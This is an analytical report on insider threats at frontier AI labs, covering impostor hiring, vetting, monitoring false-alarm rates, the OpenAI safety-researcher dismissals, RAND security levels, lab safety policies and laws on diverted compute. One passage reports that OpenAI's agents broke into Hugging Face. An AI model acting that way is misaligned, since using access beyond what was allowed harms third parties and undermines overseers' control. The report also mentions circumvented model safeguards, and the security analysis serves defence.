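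Amazon had blocked more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get IT jobs by December 2025, according to *How Amazon's CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* (Kell, 2025). That figure excludes anyone Amazon failed to spot. Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said the operatives used to invent identities but now buy those of real Americans. A conventional background check may not flag such an applicant, because the person named on the application is real and has done nothing wrong.

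Amazon therefore looks for smaller clues on résumés, such as an employer with no real operations or one of about 200 colleges that the operatives often list. Another clue is a plus sign before the phone number, which most Americans omit. But honest immigrants may include the plus sign too, and the operatives can drop it once they read about it.

Amazon now interviews more applicants in person and verifies their identity at several stages, but a stand-in can still get an applicant through an in-person interview. The United States and ten allies warned in July 2026 that North Korean IT workers increasingly use other people for interviews and even for face-to-face meetings (IC3, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, 2026; AFP's *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers* lists the allies). The group that Nisos studied paid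 Americans to attend interviews, look after company laptops and help with drug tests.

An employer therefore has to confirm that the person it interviewed is the one doing the work. The research firm Recorded Future recommends rechecking employees' identities after hiring and confirming where their laptops are. The North Korean group it studied had infiltrated at least 10 organisations and recorded internal meetings there, according to ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’*. Amazon also watches the quality of new employees' work. Schmidt said impostors write "markedly lower" quality code in the office than at home, presumably because someone helps them at home.

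According to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic told investors that people with false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more. A researcher who comes to the office every day is hard to impersonate, so a remote contractor who maintains cluster software is more likely to be an impostor. The contractor may also have more control over the machines.

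### What a background check can find

A criminal-record check finds only people the police have already caught. CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the US Secret Service studied 49 cases of insider sabotage. Their report, *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2005), found that about 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested before, so a check would have found nothing on most of them.

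Governments look further before granting a security clearance, which is permission to see secret information. Investigators examine an applicant's finances and foreign ties and interview people who know them. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance in 2013, when he copied many documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and gave them to journalists. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

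Clearances may still deter some people and keep out others, and those successes rarely become public. But an investigation before hiring cannot find a motive that develops later. Snowden has said he lost faith in the agencies while working for them. The ByteDance intern allegedly resented a decision his team made about resources after he joined.

Companies try to keep up with such changes by requiring employees to report outside jobs, investments and other conflicts of interest. Ding never told Google about either of his startups. Dishonest employees usually won't report their conflicts, so a company has to check declarations against other evidence, such as business registers and travel records. The rule still helps because an undeclared business is easier to prove than an intention to steal, and finding one gives the employer a reason to search the employee's logs.

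China has gone further by requiring some leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* notes that this could make it harder for Chinese firms to recruit, and that ambitious engineers may leave the country earlier in their careers.

### The dispute over foreign nationals

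American officials and AI companies disagreed in 2026 about whether foreign nationals should have access to the most capable models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards, so the order does not seem to have been a response to an insider. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

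Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security) cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at all US labs from frontier models. The administration left the idea out of an executive order after the industry objected.

Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, wants more federal scrutiny. According to Mint, she said a spy can be useful without stealing a whole model, just by learning what a company is working on and who its partners are. Supporters of exclusion could add that a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives at home, and that an American employer can rarely check what someone did abroad. A company also cannot take back model weights once they are stolen.

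The two cases Mint cites are weaker support for exclusion than they first appear. The judge acquitted Ding of espionage, and prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with it. Alfozan is also a permanent US resident, and American export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a ban on the same terms as the June order would not have affected his access.

Exclusion would also remove far more honest people than malicious ones, even if foreign nationals were a much greater risk. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 2,000 are foreign nationals. Five employees are malicious, and four of them are foreign. A foreign employee is then six times as likely to be malicious as an American one. If the lab excluded every foreign national, it would lose four malicious employees and 1,996 honest ones, and one malicious American would remain.

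American labs depend heavily on people from abroad. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023. In another count, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures overstate how many people a ban would affect, because some researchers are American citizens or permanent residents. The labs do not publish their own numbers.

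Khawam and Schnabel propose vetting people according to the harm they could do. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and official watch lists. Anyone who uses unreleased models, or tests them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who can move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks, which would follow the government's criteria for clearances and continue throughout employment. Defence contractors and chipmakers have long managed foreign employees' access to restricted technology in a similar way.

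Khawam and Schnabel concede that under this plan labs would probably have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests, because the government's policy is to refuse licences that would give them military technical data. The plan also requires someone to investigate employees' foreign ties, which companies do badly. Under a June 2026 presidential memorandum, federal agencies may help AI companies with vetting.

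Government help with vetting would make it easier to keep sources secret, but harder for employees to correct a mistake about themselves. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Khawam and Schnabel suggest the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the lab only a recommendation. An employee who loses access because of mistaken identity might then never learn why.

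Such mistakes have happened before. According to C4ISRNET (2026), the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud under the China Initiative and later dropped nearly all the charges. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the US agency that screens people for security clearances, told the outlet that automated vetting tools are good at finding patterns in large datasets but that people still have to judge context and intent.

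Anti-discrimination law also limits what an employer can do on its own initiative. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers to discriminate by national origin. American immigration law restricts discrimination by citizenship status, except where another law or a government contract requires it. A lab that follows a specific federal order therefore has a stronger defence than one that stops hiring people from certain countries on its own. In Mondaq, Holland & Knight advises employers to balance their efforts to identify fake workers against these duties. A company is safer asking every applicant to prove their identity in person than asking only those with foreign names.

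### Access that matches the job

Companies sometimes vet new employees and then let them read nearly everything. In November 2026, the security firm Material Security reported that suspected North Korean workers had reached onboarding at companies where any new account could open sensitive files (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data*). If those accounts had been limited to the files the job required, an impostor would have gained much less by getting hired.

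Limits of this kind also have to cover AI agents that work for an employee. Amazon has changed its login system to identify each agent and what a person has authorised it to do. Schmidt says, for example, that an agent working in customer service should not be able to access Amazon Web Services.

Khawam and Schnabel's tiers are based mostly on access to information and models. Someone who can raise quotas and job priorities but cannot access the weights might receive only the lightest check, although in the earlier estimate such an administrator diverted 2,000 accelerators for three weeks. A lab worried about compute as well as secrets would put these administrators in the top tier. There are few of them, so thorough checks would cost little.

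### Monitoring and false alarms

CERT and the Secret Service found that most of the saboteurs they studied had a grievance, often over a dismissal or a dispute at work. Most had also behaved in ways that worried their colleagues. The researchers studied only people who had committed sabotage, so they could not tell how many angry employees never do any harm, or whether looking for angry employees would help companies identify saboteurs.

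Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of them malicious, and uses a monitor that flags 80% of the malicious employees and 1% of the rest. The monitor would flag four malicious people and about 50 honest ones, so a flagged person would have about a 7% chance of being malicious. To raise that chance to 50%, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.08%.

The US National Academies made the same point about polygraphs in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Their example has 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a test that is probably more accurate than any real screening polygraph. The table compares their results with those of the monitor above and two variations on it.

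| Test | Staff | Malicious people flagged | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with 1% false alarms | 5,000 | 4 of 5 | 50 | 7% |
| Warning sign that 10% of honest staff also show | 5,000 | 4 of 5 | 500 | 0.8% |
| Two independent monitors that must agree | 5,000 | 3.2 of 5 | 0.5 | 86% |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
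| Polygraph set to accuse few honest people | 10,000 | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

American law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, so labs could not copy this method even if it worked better. The third row looks much more promising, but real monitors are rarely independent of each other. For example, an engineer working at night to meet a deadline may trigger both an alarm for unusual hours and one for large file transfers.

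The company could manage fifty false alarms if the monitor ran only once. If it ran every month and its errors were independent from month to month, it would produce about 600 false alarms a year and flag 11% of honest staff at least once. The company could look briefly at each case, for example by asking a manager whether the employee had a reason to download the files, but it could not fairly suspend anyone based on an alert alone.

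Monitoring only the most powerful staff reduces the work but does not make each alarm more reliable. If administrators are as likely as other staff to be malicious, a monitor watching 200 of them would flag about two honest ones, and each alarm would still have a 7% chance of being right. But a malicious administrator can do more damage, so each correct alarm can prevent more harm.

Monitoring also reduces employees' trust in the company. The more the company relies on personal information, such as debts, private messages or mental health, the more it learns about people who have done nothing wrong. Employees who expect their employer to treat a divorce as a security risk will be less willing to mention one. CERT researchers argued that companies should also reduce the motives for misuse by treating staff fairly and supporting them. A small survey they ran in 2016 linked better support for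 employees with fewer insider incidents, but it could not show whether one caused the other.

Khawam and Schnabel recommend that labs record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. These records would help investigators after an incident, and are easier to justify than reading private messages because they cover only the use of company systems. They would still reveal a great deal about employees who used the same models for personal advice.

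### Former spies on the payroll

AI companies have begun hiring people to recognise espionage. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, on its board in 2024 and hired Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security in 2025. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has also recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees. Anthropic's national security council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Most counter-intelligence jobs at technology companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, according to The Straits Times.

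These officers know from experience how foreign agencies approach people, which few engineers do. They can interview a flagged employee more sceptically than Google's investigator interviewed Ding. They can also train staff. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer now at the consultancy Control Risks, helps executives notice when an apparently chance meeting at a gym or coffee shop may be an attempt to recruit or blackmail them.

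The companies have also changed their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and screened-off areas, and separates rooms for meeting visitors from private ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers might have made it harder to hide a recorder in an executive conference room, but they don't stop an insider from submitting a job to a cluster from their own desk.

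Security staff have little power over the people who run the company. "Security teams don't have a veto," said Kathy Lavinder, who recruits for such teams. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, estimated that 90% of companies ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive.

Some intelligence agency practices may also work badly in a lab. Agencies expect employees to give up much of their privacy and discuss their work with very few people, but many AI researchers expect to argue openly and talk to scientists elsewhere. A former intelligence officer may see a safety researcher's unapproved conversation with an outsider as a breach, even though the researcher considers it part of the job.

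### Reporting channels and the OpenAI dismissals

Colleagues and outsiders have often noticed what monitoring missed. Capital One learned about its stolen data from a stranger's email, and Google searched Ding's history after a tip. A company that wants more tips needs a way for employees to report worries about a colleague without ruining an innocent person's career. It also has to protect people who report the company itself.

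Detecting theft can conflict with protecting whistleblowers because a whistleblower can look much like a thief. An employee who is worried about safety may collect documents, criticise managers and talk to people outside the company. A monitor trained on leaks would probably flag all three behaviours.

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said an investigation found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies a week later, and the company answered the next day. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts.

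Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He said a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Both men believe their safety work was the real reason they were fired. Wang wrote that others at OpenAI would now fear losing their jobs if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

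OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In its reply, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the letter described. It said it forgives good-faith mistakes and is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not specify what information the researchers had mishandled, and said it generally keeps such matters private.

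Neither account is conclusive. An employer can have good reasons not to describe a leak publicly, and researchers who work with an outside evaluator can still share more with it than they are allowed to. But OpenAI has asked outsiders to accept its conclusion without seeing the evidence, and the work of the people involved had helped expose one of its failures.

The dismissals could discourage whistleblowers even if OpenAI was right, because employees cannot see what the three did wrong and so cannot tell what they can safely do. To reduce this effect, a company could write down in advance what staff may give each outside evaluator and who can approve exceptions. It could also give a dismissed employee written reasons and let someone outside management review the evidence in confidence. These steps would require little money or effort and would not hurt a company with a sound case.

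### When someone leaves

More than half of the saboteurs whom CERT and the Secret Service studied were former employees, and fewer than half of all the saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. Some had created hidden accounts or knew shared passwords, so closing a former employee's own account may not end their access. Five months after he resigned from Cisco, Ramesh reportedly used a cloud key that the company had not cancelled.

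When an engineer leaves, a company with a large accelerator fleet should look for jobs that the engineer scheduled to start later or left running under a team's account. If nobody stops or reassigns these jobs, they can use accelerators long after the engineer has left.

In its later work on stolen intellectual property, CERT found that many thieves took it within about a month of leaving. Companies therefore often search a departing employee's recent activity. A 30-day search when Ding resigned on 26 December 2023 would have found the 66 files that Google already knew about but missed the hundreds he had uploaded in 2022. When someone who has worked with the most valuable secrets leaves, it makes sense to search their activity over the whole period of employment, where the logs exist.

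How quickly a company removes a departing employee's access depends on the risk. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building after the meeting where he learned that OpenAI no longer trusted him. An immediate exit leaves an angry employee no time to delete anything, but it humiliates the employee if the company has made a mistake. For an ordinary resignation, a company can remove administrative permissions on the day the employee gives notice and leave email and shared documents open until the last day.

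### Which measures help against compute diversion

Most of these measures began as ways to protect secrets. The table gives a judgement of how well each would work against an insider who wanted a company's accelerators rather than its secrets.

| Measure | Leaks | Diverted compute |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and background checks | Keep out some thieves | Equally useful, since the person never gets an account |
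| Disclosure of outside interests | Can reveal a rival employer or a buyer | Weak; a private job may involve nobody else |
| Access tied to role | Limits what a person can read | Strong, if it covers quotas and priorities |
| Monitoring of files and messages | Direct, with many false alarms | Little effect |
| Closed rooms and checks for recorders | Direct | None |
| Reports from colleagues | Useful when someone notices copying or outside work | Useful when a team loses machines or gets a strange order |
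| Removal of access on departure | Prevents further copying | Strong, if it covers keys and scheduled jobs |

To catch diverted compute, a company has to monitor jobs more than people. False alarms are also a problem here. In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers who each start five jobs a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of jobs would raise 50 false alarms a day. But the company can reduce that number by checking only people whose total use is unusually large. Asking what a job is for is also less intrusive than asking why someone seems unhappy, and an honest researcher can usually explain a job in a sentence.

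An executive who openly orders an allocation of accelerators would pass nearly all of these checks. The administrators and researchers who carry out the order are the people most likely to object, but they could not explain their suspicion without describing a confidential project. They would need a contact who does not report to that executive, such as a board member, and a rule that protects them from being fired for sharing those details.

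## What security standards and laws require

AI companies largely choose these controls and checks themselves. Several outside standards and laws now set expectations, but most concern the theft, alteration or dangerous use of AI models. When an employee runs private work on a company's accelerators without stealing or altering a model, those rules apply only if the work is dangerous.

### RAND's five security levels

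AI companies and their critics often measure security on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024). The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and rates how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. Each security level is the protection a company needs against the matching class. The report is based partly on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats.

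| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege and access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | More logging, but the level does not aim to stop insiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider-threat programme, multi-party authorisation, restricted software for using the weights |
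| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Occasional integrity tests of staff, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, weights on an isolated network |

RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2. A company can therefore be well defended against ordinary hackers and still have little protection from its own staff. Level 5 was not achievable in 2024, and the researchers thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

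RAND put disgruntled employees in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. This grouping fits recruited employees less well, because a state that bribes an engineer combines the engineer's access with the resources of a level 4 or 5 attacker. Level 3 security may not be enough in that case.

In a newsletter about the study, RAND said companies could immediately reduce the number of people with access to the weights, start insider-threat programmes and hire outsiders to test their systems by attacking them. The experts disagreed about how far to cut access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to something like "the low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

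If each person has an independent 0.1% chance of being malicious, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one person with access is malicious is about 63% for 1,000 people and 3% for 30. To soften the trade-off, RAND suggested letting most staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Researchers could then run experiments on a model without being able to read the whole file.

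Neither measure does much about diverted compute. An administrator who can raise quotas may not be on the list of people with access to weights, and a researcher who can only query a model can still do so for private purposes.

The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some considered this extremely useful and cheap, and others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. A limit is more useful against the theft of large files. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights would take nearly 12 days to leave, but a 100-kilobyte list of software flaws, found by running a model on diverted accelerators, would take a tenth of a second.

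### Securing methods as well as weights

In 2026 RAND extended the scale to algorithmic insights, defining five matching levels and listing 44 ways insights can leak. The experts rated threats that work through people, such as careless conversations, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. The main defence is to divide information into compartments, more strictly at each level. As in the original scale, insider-threat programmes begin at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 could mean vetting staff to government standards and restricting researchers' travel and communication, which few labs would accept willingly.

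RAND's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much stolen methods would help an attacker. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that rate held, stealing methods two years ahead of its own would make an attacker's chips about eight times as productive. In the earlier example, where the defenders have 100 units of compute and the attackers have one, the defenders' advantage would fall from 100-fold to 12.5-fold. An insider would have to divert about 6.5% of the defenders' compute to the attackers to have the same effect.

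On that estimate, security standards are right to prioritize protecting secrets. But the comparison assumes the attackers can understand and apply the methods, which Ding's startup might have struggled to do. Diverted accelerators are useful immediately, and the insider already knows how to run them.

### Where the labs stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly RAND's level 3. This is one author's judgement, not an audit result. The essay also describes lapses that suggest the estimate may be too high. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reached the model through an outside contractor's access. Contractors are insiders, and level 3 is supposed to withstand insiders.

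Labs can also be ahead of level 3 in some respects and behind it in others. Anthropic already lets only approved programs run on its computers, which is a level 4 measure. It also limits how much data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit in software, and level 4 requires hardware enforcement.

The essay recommends a stricter standard, roughly level 4 or above, for models riskier than any the company has released. These include "helpful-only" models and models that researchers have trained to misbehave for safety experiments. To apply the standard, a lab would first need a complete list of its internal models, because some small research variants may never go through a safety evaluation. The list would also help detect diverted compute, since an employee's private copy of a model would not be on it.

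### Anthropic's promises about insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out the security the company's models needed as they became more capable. The "ASL-3" security standard was required for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic promised that such a model would be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights, including attempts by employees.

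A footnote narrowed that promise considerably. Anthropic agreed to guard against "basic" insiders but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. A sophisticated insider was anyone, regardless of skill, who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights, including a junior engineer who could ask for an hour's access.

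Until 14 May 2025, according to Anthropic's record of changes, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then extended the exclusion to every employee with access to the relevant systems, whether or not a foreign state was involved, though it called the change a minor revision. It is unclear whether staff at the cloud companies that host the weights counted as insiders.

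Anthropic left out the most capable state attackers because, it said, further testing should confirm that a stolen model would add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning doesn't apply to a lone employee, because an administrator with no training in biology would gain as much from a stolen model as any other amateur.

Although these insiders were out of scope, Anthropic still planned to make attacks by them harder. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans to end permanent access to weights, require a colleague's approval for temporary access, plant fake weights as traps, and hire outside experts to simulate an insider attack. It did not claim that these measures would be enough to stop a privileged insider.

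Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include an "eyes on everything" system that would collect logs of all critical AI-development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders". If those logs include training jobs and the accelerators each one uses, they could reveal an insider's private job.

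Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stronger. It thinks that once AI can do the work of a company's researchers, each developer should make a strong case that even malicious employees with the most access possible could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require limits on staff "up to and including the company's CEO", a rare acknowledgement that the head of a company might be the threat. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own. The limits also concern how people use its models, not who gets accelerators.

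In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's published safety goals do not cover some diverted compute. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models". A separate goal is to prevent dangerous use of its models, including inside the company. That second goal would cover an employee who secretly used an Anthropic model to plan cyberattacks, but neither goal would cover one who used Anthropic's accelerators to train a different model or run an open one.

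Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company had published its risk reports on time without testing whether an administrator could take 2,000 accelerators. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive outside the reporting line of the official who runs the policy. An administrator could use this channel to report a suspicious order, provided the order breaks the policy.

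### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In a passage quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI commits to extra "safety and security controls" during development for any model that has reached, or is likely to reach, its "Critical" level of danger. The commitment applies even if OpenAI never releases the model, which the essay describes as unusual among such policies. However, a model just below the threshold can still be more dangerous than anything on the market, and OpenAI gives few details of the extra controls.

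The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend roughly level 2, 3 or 4 security depending on what a model can do, with the highest level for models that could automate AI research. On that scale, stopping insiders becomes a goal only at level 3, so a company could meet a level 2 recommendation without any programme to deal with insider threats.

Both companies tie their security measures to particular models. If an employee ran an ordinary open model on 2,000 of the company's accelerators, the model would not trigger any extra protection, even though the danger might come from the amount of computing.

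### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its "physical infrastructure". Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign it must choose which attackers to defend against, including "insider threats". The Code's security measures address risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", and include background checks on people who could access unreleased weights.

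The Code's duty to protect physical infrastructure is meant to protect the model. An employee who used accelerators for a weekend without permission would therefore matter under the Code mainly if this exposed a model or created a large-scale risk. A lawyer could still argue that the duty includes protecting accelerators from misuse by staff.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers employees, but someone who diverts accelerators may not modify or transfer any weights. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a theft that harmed no one would not qualify. Diverting accelerators is even less likely to qualify,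 because it may not involve access to weights.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. That is less than the $2.8–3.6 million it would cost to rent the accelerators in the earlier 1% diversion example. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so a cluster administrator who reported a strange allocation might not qualify.

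New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, closely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits, which are a stronger check than a company's own account. But auditors test a company against its duties, so they would be likely to catch diverted compute only if those duties covered it.

In late September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, which the government cannot enforce in court. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor and the committee are the right people to examine who can assign accelerators and on whose authority.

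GovAI points out that the rules in California, New York and the EU built on the labs' own policies. This may help explain why the laws share the same gap. The labs wrote their policies around dangerous models, and legislators adopted that approach.

### Reporting insider risk to regulators

The parts of the California, New York and EU rules that deal with internal use of AI models come closest to covering diverted compute. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, all three sets of rules require developers to plan for the risks of using their own models internally and to report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. An insider who ran thousands of copies of an unreleased model would create such a risk.

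The guide proposes one report format to satisfy all three sets of rules. Whenever a developer began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this was safe. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a regulator who waited for the public release would have learned about the risk late.

Under the proposal, developers would send most indicators of insider threats to regulators in confidence. This is sensible, because employees could use a public list of what a company monitors to work out what it does not monitor. However, outside researchers could not check whether the regulator had asked good questions.

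Useful indicators for compute might include how many people can raise a quota without a second approval, how large a job one person can start, and how many accelerator-hours a company cannot match to an approved project. Reporting these numbers would reveal little about the company's research.

### How the rules compare

The table asks of each text whether it covers theft by staff, and whether it covers staff who divert compute.

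| Text | Theft of weights or secrets | Diversion of compute | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels for weights | Weights, with insiders from level 3 | No | Nobody, unless a company hires a reviewer |
| RAND's levels for insights | Methods, with insider programmes from level 3 | No | Nobody, unless a company hires a reviewer |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Weights, but not against staff with access to them | No | Anthropic, with independent testing |
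| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Yes, through logs and other controls | Partly, if the logs cover accelerator use | An outside reviewer, on procedures only |
| OpenAI's framework | Yes, with extra controls for the most dangerous models | Not directly | Mainly OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Weights, with insiders from RAND's level 3 | No | Mainly Google DeepMind |
| EU Code of Practice | Weights, with insiders as a named threat | Only through the risks of internal use | The EU's AI Office |
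| California's SB 53 | Unreleased weights | Only through the risks of internal use | The state, without a compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | The state |
| White House accord | Only through general internal controls | Only through general internal controls | An outside auditor, without legal force |

### Whether compute needs a duty of its own

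Supporters of a separate duty can argue that a company's losses are a poor guide to the public's. Suppose a lab faces a 5% chance each year of a diversion that would cost it $3 million. Its expected loss is $150,000 a year, so it has no commercial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If one in 100 such diversions led to a cyberattack that cost other people $10 billion, the public's expected loss would be $5 million a year, about 33 times the lab's.

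Commercial interest is weakest as a safeguard when an executive orders the allocation, because the executive helps to decide what the company's interests are.

Laws aimed at AI developers can also fail to cover the companies that own the accelerators. Google and Microsoft train powerful models themselves, but a cloud company that only rents out accelerators may have no duties under SB 53, even though its platform engineers could access thousands of them.

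The case against a new law is that accelerators are scarce and expensive, so companies already have commercial reasons to protect them. Banerjee and Aarne expect such reasons to lead companies to guard against outages, and they should lead companies to guard against stolen machine time as well. Many existing controls, such as least privilege, second approvals and good logs, make it harder to steal weights or take machines. No public case yet involves a strategically important diversion at an AI lab, so a new law would address a danger that nobody has documented.

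The offence would also be hard to define, because companies often let teams run low-priority jobs beyond their quotas. If a lab had to report every job that looked unapproved, a regulator might receive dozens of false alarms a day from that lab alone.

These objections are stronger against a broad reporting duty than a narrow one. A law could require a company to report, in confidence, any case in which one person or group uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP without authorisation over a six-month period. That is about 700,000 hours on an H100, or $1.9 million at the rental price of $2.74 an hour. Very few honest mistakes would be that large. In the earlier estimates, the scheduler administrator, the cloud platform engineer and the executive would exceed this threshold, but the researcher hiding work inside a team's quota would not.

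A company can only report what it notices, so an auditor would have to check its monitoring with unannounced test jobs like those suggested earlier. The rule for executives would have to be different, because their allocations look authorised. For projects above the threshold, a board member or someone else outside the executive's control could confirm what the computing is for.

Banerjee and Aarne want the government to organise test attacks on AI companies' infrastructure and set up a centre where developers and security agencies can share information about threats. They are concerned with hidden tampering with models, but both ideas would also work for diverted compute. Test attacks and confidential reports would also show how often diversion happens. Legislators would need to know this before requiring anything more expensive.
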